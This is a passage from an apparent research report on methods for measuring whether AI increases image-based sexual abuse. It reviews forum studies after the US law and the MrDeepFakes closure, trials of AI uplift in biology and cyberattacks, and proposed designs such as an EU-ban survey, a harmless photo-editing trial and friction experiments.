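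Their method, synthetic control, needs one series that the event should affect and several that it should not. On Website A, the affected series was the weekly number of posts in the section for fakes, and the unaffected ones came from sections for other kinds of sexual material. A program looks for a weighted mix of the unaffected sections that follows the fakes section as closely as possible before the event. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the posts in each unaffected section in week t, the expected number of fake posts is

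Ŷ(t) = w₁X₁(t) + w₂X₂(t) + … + wₙXₙ(t)

The weights stay fixed after the event, and the estimated effect is the actual number minus Ŷ. Suppose that before the event, a mix of 60% of one section and 40% of another matches the fakes section, at 1,000 posts a week. After the event, the two sections have 1,300 and 650 posts a week, so Ŷ is 0.6 × 1,300 + 0.4 × 650 = 1,040. If the fakes section has 1,700, the estimated effect is 660 additional posts a week.

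Some gap would appear even if the event had no effect, because no mix matches a section perfectly. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore ran placebo tests, in which they treated each of the other sections in turn as if the event had affected it and measured the gaps. A section that is hard to match has large gaps before and after the event, so they divided the average squared gap after the event by the average before it. If the fakes section has the largest ratio of the 27 sections, the p-value is 1/27, or about 0.037.

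| Series | Average weekly gap | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, posts on Adult Requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, posts of fakes | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, newly active contributors of such posts | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
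| Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

The gaps are averages over the 23 weeks to the end of September 2025. They are large on two of the sites, at about half of an average week's posts in Website A's fakes section and a third on the 4chan board. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure moved activity between sites without suppressing it.

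The evidence that activity did not collapse is strong, but the evidence that these events caused the increase is weaker. On Website A, posting began to diverge from its expected path in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the UK's Online Safety Act, under which platforms faced a deadline on 16 March. When they moved the start of the event to that date, the ratio for posts rose from 79 to 635. Much of the rise in the ratio probably occurred because the weeks of early divergence no longer counted against the fit, which suggests that whatever changed on Website A changed before the vote.

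The 4chan result has a p-value of 0.1, the lowest the test could produce with only ten series to compare. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat it as significant for that reason, but a result that would occur by chance one time in ten is not strong evidence. The whole site was also offline from 14 to 25 April. Requests saved up during those days could explain some of the early surge, though probably not a gap averaged over five months.

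Better AI tools are another possible cause, and synthetic control cannot rule them out. The method assumes that no other event affected only the series being studied. But the comparison sections mostly contain other kinds of pornography, so an improvement in image or video generators would increase posts of fakes without increasing posts in those sections. The open video model that Cui and colleagues linked to two-thirds of the fake videos on 4chan first appeared in February 2025. On Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" rose while those tagged "Fakes" did not, which fits an improvement in AI at least as well as an influx from MrDeepFakes. Website B had also introduced the "AI-generated" tag only recently, and use of a new tag tends to grow as users discover it.

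Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite an earlier count of 1,880 people who had ever posted images or videos on MrDeepFakes. But Website A alone gained 111 additional newly active contributors a week, or more than 2,500 over 23 weeks. Some of these were returning users, because anyone who had not posted for two months counted as newly active, and some were probably people who had only looked at MrDeepFakes and now began to post. Even so, relocation alone does not easily explain the increase.

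The study also did not test the law's full effect. The removal duty took effect only on 19 May 2026, after the data end, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign that the sites were taking fakes down. Users seem to have noticed the lack of enforcement. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros and colleagues quote a 4chan user who asked in October 2025 whether the new law had led to any arrests, and another who answered that it had not.

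The largest problem with using posts to measure uplift is that they track sharing rather than creation. A former MrDeepFakes user who uploads an old collection to Website A adds many posts but no new fakes, and the same picture can appear on all three sites. Activity on the 4chan board tracks creation more closely because most threads begin with a request, but some requesters may previously have paid for fakes on MrDeepFakes. Website A's fakes section allows only fakes of people with some degree of fame, so its growth is weak evidence about abuse of classmates and former partners.

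Even perfect data on creation would not have made this a test of what AI adds, because generators remained available throughout and the Act penalises sharing real photographs as well as fakes. If all image abuse had fallen after the vote, fear of punishment would have been the most likely explanation.

### Interrupted time series and the release of ChatGPT

An interrupted time series dispenses with the comparison sections. The researcher fits a trend to the data before an event, extends it, and checks whether the later data depart from it. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, applied the method to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Their subject was cybercrime in general, but the design is one that researchers on image abuse might be tempted to copy. The model is

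Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃s

where Y is the number of reports in a week, t is the number of weeks since the data began, D is 0 before the release and 1 after it, and s is the number of weeks since the release. β₁ is the trend that was already under way. β₂ is the sudden jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in the weekly trend afterwards.

Luu and Samuel used data from two public reporting services. One lists internet addresses that administrators have reported for malicious activity, such as hacking attempts and spam. Based on the earlier trend, about 4.6 million addresses a week would have been reported by late 2022. Luu and Samuel estimated a jump of 1.12 million above that level (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.61 million), or about 24%. The other service collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. Those reports jumped by an estimated 722 a week (416 to 1,028) above an expected level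 of about 950, and the weekly count then grew by a further 10 each week.

Both jumps remained when Luu and Samuel used a second statistical model, which allows for one week's figure tending to resemble the last. The faster growth in scam reports was no longer statistically significant in that model, which also controlled for the price of Bitcoin. Its confidence interval ran from a decline of 10 reports a week to an increase of 37.

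A jump on one date is evidence that something changed around then, but anything else that changed at the time could also explain it. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and left many customers angry, alert to fraud and exposed to offers of help in recovering their money. Controlling for Bitcoin's price would not account for that. The count of malicious addresses can also change when a few large organisations connect their security software to the reporting service. The speed of the jump is suspicious too. Criminals would have needed time to work out how a chatbot could help them, so a rise over several months would have been more convincing.

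Luu and Samuel caution against reading the results as proof of cause. They mention that a control series could help rule out other explanations, but their analysis has none. A good control is hard to find when an event reaches every country at once, because nobody is left unaffected. Italy was a partial exception during their study period. ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks in April 2023 after the data protection authority intervened. A dip in Italian attacks alone would have been better evidence than a worldwide jump, although attackers often use machines in other countries and some Italians got around the block.

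Studies of image abuse have the additional problem that the tools arrived in several stages, so no single date marks their release. A researcher who tried each plausible date would probably find a jump in abuse at one of them by chance.

### Events that could identify uplift

A more informative event would change access to AI tools for some people and not for others, while leaving older methods of abuse alone. The simplest analysis is a difference-in-differences:

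Effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group)

Anything that affects both groups, such as a worldwide scandal or a better open model, cancels out. Researchers can also estimate how much of the AI-involved abuse was additional by applying the formula to it and then to all image abuse. If a ban prevents 100 AI-involved cases but total cases fall by only 60, offenders replaced the other 40 with abuse by other means. In the notation used for the Australian survey, d is then 0.4 for the AI-involved cases that the ban prevented.

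National bans on nudification tools would suit this approach if countries adopted them at different times. Each country could serve as a comparison until its own ban began, and an unrelated change in abuse that coincided with one country's ban would be unlikely to coincide with several others. However, governments tend to act after a scandal, when reports are unusually high and would probably fall even without a ban. Laws that punish making or sharing fakes are less useful for this purpose than bans on tools, because they increase the fear of punishment and may also deter people from sharing real images.

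Removals from app stores could let researchers compare pupils within a single school. *It Takes a Forum* cites investigations that found more than 100 nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores. If one company removed them several months before the other, researchers could compare offending by pupils with iPhones and pupils with Android phones, who are subject to the same laws and similar social norms. They would have to count offenders rather than victims, because a victim's phone does not determine which app a classmate uses. Offenders who borrowed the other type of phone would make the effect look smaller than it was.

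In May 2025, a major model-sharing site banned models of real people and removed those that users had trained to depict particular individuals. Medeiros and colleagues found a brief spike in mentions of models and other resources on 4chan in July and August, which could mean that users were looking for replacements. But their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't be used to tell whether the summer was unusual. The ban also came within weeks of the House vote and the closure of MrDeepFakes, which makes its effect hard to separate from theirs.

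A better test of that ban would compare celebrities who had a model on the site with equally famous people who did not. If new fakes of the first group fell relative to those of the second, the models had contributed to the number of fakes. A null result would be hard to interpret, because most of the removed models that Cui and colleagues traced remained available from an archive. The result would apply mainly to celebrities, since private individuals such as classmates rarely had a model to remove.

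Changes that companies make for their own reasons can also be informative. In October 2025, one nudification app changed its terms so that it could cancel its rewards programme and take back users' free credits. Medeiros and colleagues then saw a sharp fall in Reddit posts mentioning the app, and many of the remaining posts were complaints about lost credits. This is good evidence that the rewards had led people to advertise the app. It is unknown whether fewer people made fakes, and some users moved to other apps. X's restrictions on Grok could have been a more direct test if anyone had collected comparable data beforehand.

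### A study of the European ban

The European Union's ban on nudification apps is the largest opportunity so far to separate new abuse from abuse that would have happened anyway. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it covers AI systems that companies place on the market to create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, as well as systems that lack reasonable safety measures against such use. By 5 December, the ban had applied for three days, far too short for an effect on abuse to appear in surveys or police statistics.

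The ban is complicated to study because it starts in every member state at once, so the comparison has to come from outside the EU. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that companies' duties to watermark AI-generated content, which make it easier to detect, begin on the same day. Victims and platforms may therefore recognise more fakes, and recorded AI-involved abuse could rise even as the true number falls.

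A workable study would use anonymous surveys of pupils aged 14 to 18 and compare 2025 with 2027. A baseline from late 2026 would be too late because services may have started to withdraw once negotiators reached a deal, which the European Commission welcomed on 7 May in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Researchers would have to ask about 2025 soon, before memories fade further, and about 2027 early in 2028. Pupils will remember 2025 less well, but that should affect both groups alike. A long-running national survey would be better. For example, *Adolescent Cyberviolence in South Korea* draws on national data from 2017 to 2024.

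The main outcome should be the share of pupils targeted by any sexual image abuse during the year, whether the image was real or fake and whether the offender shared it or only threatened to. If offenders switched from fake images to real ones, a count of fakes alone would fall even if just as many pupils were abused. The survey should separately ask victims whether AI was involved, and ask all pupils whether they had made a sexual image of someone without permission and which tool they used. The answers about tools would show whether the ban had reduced use, and would include some fakes that nobody shared.

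The comparison group should consist of pupils in countries with similar rates of abuse in 2025, no ban on the tools and no major change in the relevant law by the end of 2027. Britain would be a poor choice because of its new offence of creating sexual deepfakes. If enough countries had earlier surveys, a synthetic control could weight them to match the EU's previous trend. Solicitation by adults would be a useful check, since the ban should hardly affect it. If solicitation fell in the EU by as much as image abuse did, something other than the ban would probably be responsible.

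The following numbers are invented.

| Victims per 1,000 pupils | AI-involved, 2025 | AI-involved, 2027 | All image abuse, 2025 | All image abuse, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU countries | 10 | 7 | 30 | 28 |
| Comparison countries | 10 | 11 | 30 | 31 |

AI-involved abuse fell by 3 cases per 1,000 pupils in the EU and rose by 1 elsewhere, so the ban prevented 4 cases per 1,000. By the same method, the ban reduced all image abuse by 3 cases per 1,000. Three-quarters of the prevented AI cases would therefore not have happened without AI, and offenders replaced the other quarter with image abuse that didn't involve AI. If the same proportion held for the AI-involved victims in the Australian survey, AI would have raised the prevalence of image sharing there by about 24%.

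The study would count against uplift only if AI-involved abuse and the use of nudification tools both fell clearly in the EU relative to the comparison countries, while total image abuse stayed level. That would mean offenders had switched to other methods. If use of the tools did not fall, the study would show only that the ban had failed, perhaps because people ran open models at home or reached foreign services. If operators withdrew from every country at once, the comparison countries would lose the tools too, and the estimated effect would be too small.

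The study would need about 100,000 pupils in each group in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall of 3 per 1,000 in this example, and more after allowing for the similarity of pupils at the same school. Even then, an estimate of no change in image abuse overall would have a margin of error of about 2 per 1,000. If 4 AI cases per 1,000 had been prevented, that estimate would rule out that much more than half of them were additional, but not that a third were.

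## What uplift experiments in other fields can lend

Experimenters can decide who gets AI tools, without waiting for a law to change access as a study of the European ban must. Researchers in biology and cybersecurity have run randomised trials to test whether AI helps novices with dangerous kinds of work, assigning participants by chance to use AI or work without it. These trials measure capability uplift, and their results range from no detectable benefit to a fourfold increase in the odds of success.

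### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

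The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They blocked AI tools on the second group's devices and network. Both groups could read online forums but could not post on them or message anyone for help. Everyone had four hours of chatbot training before the assignment, so the training could not favour one group.

The main outcome was completing three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

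Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group finished about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of those steps the AI group had the higher completion rate. After the planned analysis, they added a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, and used it to estimate that AI raises success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

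### Novices at a computer

The uplift was much larger when the work took place entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. The comparison was again internet access without AI. Forty-seven participants had a scientific or technical background and worked on long coding and design problems, either with or without AI. The other ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions from task to task. This allows each person's results with AI to be compared with their own results without it, but the conditions were not assigned at random, and ten people is a small sample for so many questions.

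With AI, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they rise by a larger factor than accuracy does. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The difference is larger when the baseline is high, and the same odds ratio would raise a success rate of 50% to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

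Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On several sets, though, AI alone outscored novices using AI. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% and novices using AI scored 25%, presumably because they sometimes overruled good answers or did not know what to ask.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear uplift on a long virology problem, where the internet group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53. They had given both groups the published paper that contained the main method. They suggest that AI had less to add because participants could read the method instead of having to search for it.

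The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar result for written work. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure, compared with a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

### A trial of simulated cyberattacks

AISI commissioned RAND to run a comparable trial in cybersecurity. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants with different levels of skill attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants could use AI. Each attack was a chain of challenges, and the two groups generally showed no statistically significant difference in how many people completed a whole chain. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains.

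On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. These figures are imprecise. If about half of the participants were novices, the margin of error on the 18 points would be roughly 15 to 20 points, and the difference between the two groups' gains would be even less certain. Novices gained most on the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skill and motivation to continue. If they are right, capability and willingness are harder to separate than the trial's design assumes, because people who find the start easy may also try harder.

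The results went out of date within months. In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to newer AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as giving advice. Participants in the original trial had a chatbot and up to eight hours. The agents solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total, and the person directing them needed no knowledge of cybersecurity.

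### Why written and hands-on results differ

A chatbot can supply the whole answer to a written question, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry out its advice. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A few months later, o3 was one of the models available in the laboratory trial, where 73 of the 77 people with AI did not complete the main sequence.

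Novices also have trouble recognising a wrong answer. The chatbots in the trial often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often. An expert might have noticed the errors and asked again.

Some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Romero-Severson and colleagues saw a related problem while preparing a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. An early version used a chatbot that could process video and speech, and volunteers repeatedly received instructions from it to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based uplift, such as a better written plan, from "real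 uplift", which means that an untrained person can do the work competently.

A hard manual step can make uplift hard to detect even when it leaves the ratio between groups unchanged. Suppose AI doubles the share of people who can plan an experiment from 30% to 60%, but only 10% of those planners can do the manual work, with or without AI. The share who finish still doubles, from 3% to 6%, but in groups of 77 that is about two people compared with five, a difference that chance could easily produce.

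Making fake images resembles the computer-based tasks more than the laboratory ones, because the software's output is the finished product. A nudification service resembles the agents in RAND's second study, because the customer doesn't have to act on any advice. The weak laboratory result is therefore no reason to expect weak uplift in making fake images.

### Methods worth copying

All three experiments gave their control groups internet access. A trial of image tools should likewise allow its control group ordinary editing software and online tutorials. At least one condition should also allow help from other people, which Hong and colleagues banned to simulate a novice working alone.

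Random assignment keeps differences between people from being mistaken for effects of the tool. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest in which 120 teams using AI completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. The contest had far more teams than any of the trials, but they chose for themselves whether to use AI. Those that built an AI system may well have been more skilled or committed to begin with.

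The same problem can arise within a randomised trial when participants decide how much to use the chatbot. In AISI's own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed, whereas Hong and colleagues found no such association for the cell-growing task. Because participants chose their own level of use, neither finding shows what more use would do. Dropouts cause a similar problem. In their main analysis, Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Among those who attended regularly, the success rates for growing cells were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it (p = 0.025). This result looks stronger than the main one, but people who stay for eight weeks with a chatbot may differ from people who stay without one.

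Measuring each step is useful when few people finish the whole task. But anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so the lead at 21 of 22 steps in the laboratory trial is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a task into segments that a person can start even after failing the previous one. An image trial could do this by giving everyone a working tool after the search for one ends, so that people who found nothing can still attempt the editing.

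Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis before seeing the results, which stops researchers from choosing a definition of success that favours one conclusion. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began, then registered a detailed analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. After the trial ended, but still without knowing the groups, they reduced the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original threshold. Readers can judge this change because the researchers had recorded the original figure. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon researchers also fixed their criteria for "material" uplift in advance, and had experts grade written plans without knowing which writers had used AI.

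### Equivalence tests

A result that is "not statistically significant" is not evidence of no effect, though it is often mistaken for it. In the laboratory trial, for example, the interval for the main outcome includes a doubling of the success rate. An equivalence test is more useful because researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then test whether the data rule out effects of that size.

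The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range of effects that the researchers regard as unimportant. At the 5% level, both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside that range. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that might concern a safety evaluator. In the laboratory trial, the 90% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 2.2. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold increase in completing the whole procedure, but it is inconclusive about a twofold increase.

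A fivefold limit would be far too high for interpersonal abuse, because there are so many potential offenders. An absolute limit would work better, such as an increase of one percentage point in the share of people who make an abusive image. If the true share were 1% in both groups, a trial would need about 1,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of that size.

### Stricter standards and larger samples

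The number of participants a trial needs depends on its power, which is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. When two groups have success rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40% takes about 80 people per group. *Uptake* is the share of people who choose to do something, and detecting a rise in it from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 people per group. Both rates double, but with groups of 80, the rise in uptake would mean about one person in one group and two in the other.

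*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes 33 recommendations, including a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that false positives can mislead a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a dangerous effect, so they keep the usual 5% significance level but want 95% power. The table shows the trade-offs of each choice.

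| People needed per group | 80% power, p < 0.05 | 95% power, p < 0.05 | 80% power, p < 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rises from 20% to 40% | 80 | 130 | 130 |
| Uptake rises from 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 3,800 | 3,900 |

Either 95 per cent power or the stricter significance standard requires about two-thirds more participants. For a trial of how people respond to image tools, missing a real effect seems the worse error, since a false alarm would probably lead to an unnecessary delay or warning in an app. The extra participants would therefore be better used to reach 95 per cent power. Under the stricter significance standard, none of the laboratory trial's favourable results for the cell-growing task would count as established.

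Power calculations are unreliable when the success rates they assume are wrong. Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the forecasters they consulted predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rate without AI was 6.6%, and detecting a doubling of that rate would have taken more than 300 people per group. A pilot study would reduce the risk of such a mistake, but it would have to be larger than the one at Los Alamos, where three of five people with AI and one of five without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished.

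### What volunteers cannot reproduce

People in uplift trials attempt a task because a researcher asked them to and usually paid them. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant an attacker to impersonate, with a life history and motives. This may help someone write a more realistic plan, but playing a resentful character for a day doesn't show whether that person would hurt anyone. Payment also distorts how long people keep trying. A jealous former partner might work all night on a fake, and a bored teenager might give up after five minutes, but a volunteer paid by the hour has no reason to do either.

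The difference matters less in the biology trials, which measure what a determined attacker could achieve, than in image abuse, where the main unknown is how many people will act. Even in biology, experts do not expect harm to rise as much as capability. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is only an opinion about a hypothetical result, but the gap between the two figures reflects everything an attacker needs besides laboratory skill.

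An image trial must not create a victim, which also limits its realism. A biologist can replace a dangerous virus with a much safer one that requires similar work, but a sexual image made against someone's will has no safe equivalent. If the person in the photograph consents, the act is no longer abuse, and a leak could still harm them.

Modern tools also require so little skill that a trial has little to measure. If 5% of novices could make a convincing picture by hand and 90% could with an app, a trial would need only about ten people per group to show the difference. Detecting the difference between two apps with success rates of 95% and 98% would take nearly 600 people per group, though a difference that small would hardly matter to a victim.

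### A trial with harmless pictures

A skill trial could still fill a gap in the baseline by measuring how long a novice takes to make a convincing picture without AI. Researchers could randomly assign 240 adults with no photo-editing experience to three equal groups. The first would have ordinary editing software and the internet, without AI. The second would also have a mainstream AI image editor. The third would have the same resources as the first but could also ask a skilled editor, employed by the researchers, to make the picture. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much AI adds for someone who can get a skilled person to do the work.

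Each participant would receive separate photographs of two consenting adults and have two hours to make a picture in which the two appear to be standing together in a park. The adults would be fully dressed, and participants would not alter their bodies. This is harder than changing the colour of a coat because it also requires matching light, skin and posture, which once made sexual fakes difficult. The researchers would also give the task to the AI editor alone.

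Ten acquaintances of the people in the photographs would then judge each result. They would see it mixed with real photographs and would not be told how it was made. An attempt would count as a success if at least half of the judges thought the picture was real. The main outcome would be the share of participants who had succeeded after 10 minutes, 30 minutes and two hours. The researchers would record time spent learning, working and waiting separately, and note the step at which each unsuccessful participant stopped. Participants who left early would count as failures.

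Romero-Severson and colleagues advise that a task should remain safe even when participants make mistakes, and an image trial should also be safe if they deliberately break the rules. Participants should work on supervised computers that prevent them from copying or uploading the photographs. The adults depicted should be able to withdraw at any time and have every picture of themselves deleted. An ethics committee should approve these arrangements before recruitment begins. Los Alamos obtained an ethics review for its pilot even though the task involved only harmless bacteria and a common protein.

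With 80 people per group, the trial could detect a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%. The real gap between AI and hand editing is probably much larger, so most of the sample would be there to estimate accurately how long each method takes. For example, 85% might succeed with AI in ten minutes, 10% by hand in two hours, and 70% through the hired editor. That last result would suggest that the skill barrier was low for anyone willing to ask, and that AI mainly removed the need to involve another person.

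### Whether a harmless task predicts the harmful one

The park photograph is a proxy task, a safe substitute for the task researchers care about. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to test such substitutes. They describe each task with 18 numbers, covering the thinking it requires, the subjects a person must know, the resources involved and the risks. A formula then combines the numbers for two tasks into a similarity score.

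The next step is to measure AI's uplift on many pairs of tasks, each consisting of a proxy and a target, and to calculate the correlation between the two sets of results. If tools that help a lot with the proxies also help a lot with the targets, the correlation is high. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a minimum of 0.25. They then estimate how the chance of passing this test depends on the similarity score S:

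P(valid) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S))

In the worked example from biology, S is 0.78, β₀ is 0.75 and β₁ is 1.59, which gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. The two β values are illustrative, and with them even a proxy that had nothing in common with its target (S = 0) would have a 68% chance of being valid. The example therefore shows how the calculation works but not how reliable real proxies are.

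The threshold is also lenient, because at a correlation of 0.25, results on the proxy explain only about 6% of the variation in results on the target. Elsewhere in the same paper, Vaccaro and colleagues ask for a proxy to explain more than 25%, which requires a correlation above 0.5. The higher standard would be better for a trial that might influence the law.

A more basic difficulty is that the test requires measuring performance on the target task, which no ethics committee would allow for sexual images. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first showing that a proxy predicts performance on other safe tasks that resemble it, and only then extending the findings to a dangerous one. For images, researchers could check whether results for the park photograph predict results for replacing a face, changing a uniform or removing a passer-by, all with consenting adults. If they did, it would be reasonable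 to assume that the proxy also predicts how easily someone could alter a picture in a harmful way. But this would validate the proxy only as a measure of skill. Putting two people in a park doesn't require overcoming any moral reluctance, so the task cannot predict who would abuse someone.

### Measuring willingness

Researchers can use vignette experiments to study that choice without anyone making an image. They write a short story and randomly vary one detail. In one version, a man who has just been rejected could make a fake image of the woman in a minute with an app he already has. In another, it would take him an evening. Readers say how likely he is to do it, how wrong it would be and whether they would be tempted in his place. Other versions could vary the price, the risk of discovery or whether his friends have done the same.

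The method can separate obstacles that change together in real life. If readers become much more tempted when the task gets quicker but hardly respond to price, time is probably the stronger barrier. Testing whether time matters more for curiosity than for revenge would require a larger sample, since *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that such interactions take about four times as many people to test as a main effect.

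Survey answers about temptation are weak evidence of what people would do, because someone who is calm while taking a survey may not know how he would act when angry. Asking people to rate their temptation from 0 to 100 requires fewer participants than counting those who say they would definitely do it, but a rise in the average from 3 to 5 could mean that many readers disapprove slightly less or that a few would really act. Researchers should also restrict such studies to adults and avoid naming any tool, because the story could give someone the idea.

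Friction experiments observe behaviour directly. A platform that refuses requests to undress people in photographs could add a short step before the refusal. When its filter detected such a request, half of the users would immediately see a button to continue, and the other half would wait a minute for the same button. The platform would then refuse everyone, so neither group would receive an abusive image. The outcome would be the share of each group that pressed the button.

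Such an experiment would need far fewer people than one on the general public, because everyone in it has already tried to make an image. If 60% of users continued without a delay and 50% continued after one, about 390 people per group would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power. The platform should assign users to groups, rather than individual requests, or a person who tried repeatedly could end up in both. It should also count the people in each group who come back later with the same request.

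The result would apply only to people who had already made a request, so it would not capture how an easy tool tempts people to ask in the first place. Someone who left during the delay might also go straight to a nudification website. Telling users about the experiment in advance would change what they do, so an independent committee would have to decide whether a one-minute wait before a refusal is harmless enough to test without their consent. That case seems fairly easy to make, but a platform should not approve its own experiment.

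### The case against running such studies

There are good reasons to doubt that such trials are worthwhile. A one-step app is obviously easier than editing by hand, so a trial might spend a large sum confirming this while helplines lack money. Publishing success rates could advertise the tools. A company might also cite an inconclusive trial as proof that its product is safe. And since RAND's agents overtook its human participants within months, the findings may describe products that people no longer use.

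Romero-Severson and colleagues think that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation for formal hypothesis tests to make sense in uplift studies. They would rather have detailed observations of how AI helps or fails. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report similar complaints from interviews with 16 people who had experience of such trials. The interviewees said that models change quickly, participants have very different experience of AI, and control groups are hard to keep away from it.

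These objections are persuasive against a large trial of how well novices can use the latest app, but weaker against the other experiments. Variation between people is a reason to recruit more participants and observe them closely, and random assignment still prevents the differences from systematically favoring one group. Harmless tasks don't teach anyone how to abuse, and researchers can publish results without naming products. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board review the risks of publication before they released their findings. An equivalence test with a limit set in advance would also make it harder for a company to present an inconclusive result as reassuring.

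Trials can also correct confident forecasts. The forecasters who expected AI to more than double success in the laboratory trial were wrong, and their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Closer agreement doesn't make the forecasts right, but it gives policymakers less reason to pick whichever expert suits them.

The strongest candidate is the friction experiment, because it measures how people respond to obstacles, which probably changes more slowly than the software. A measurement of how quickly novices can edit a photograph will be out of date with the next model, but if an experiment found that a one-minute wait stops one in six people who want to undress someone in a picture, the designers of the next app could still use that result.

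## Stalking, harassment and impersonation with text and voice tools

Most abuse through words never required much skill, unlike making fake sexual images, so AI has little skill barrier to remove. Anyone with a phone can ring a former partner 50 times a night. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 48% of people worldwide have experienced online hate or harassment, and most of the people responsible presumably needed no AI. If AI increases this abuse, it is probably by helping abusers do more of it, keep it up for longer or be more convincing.

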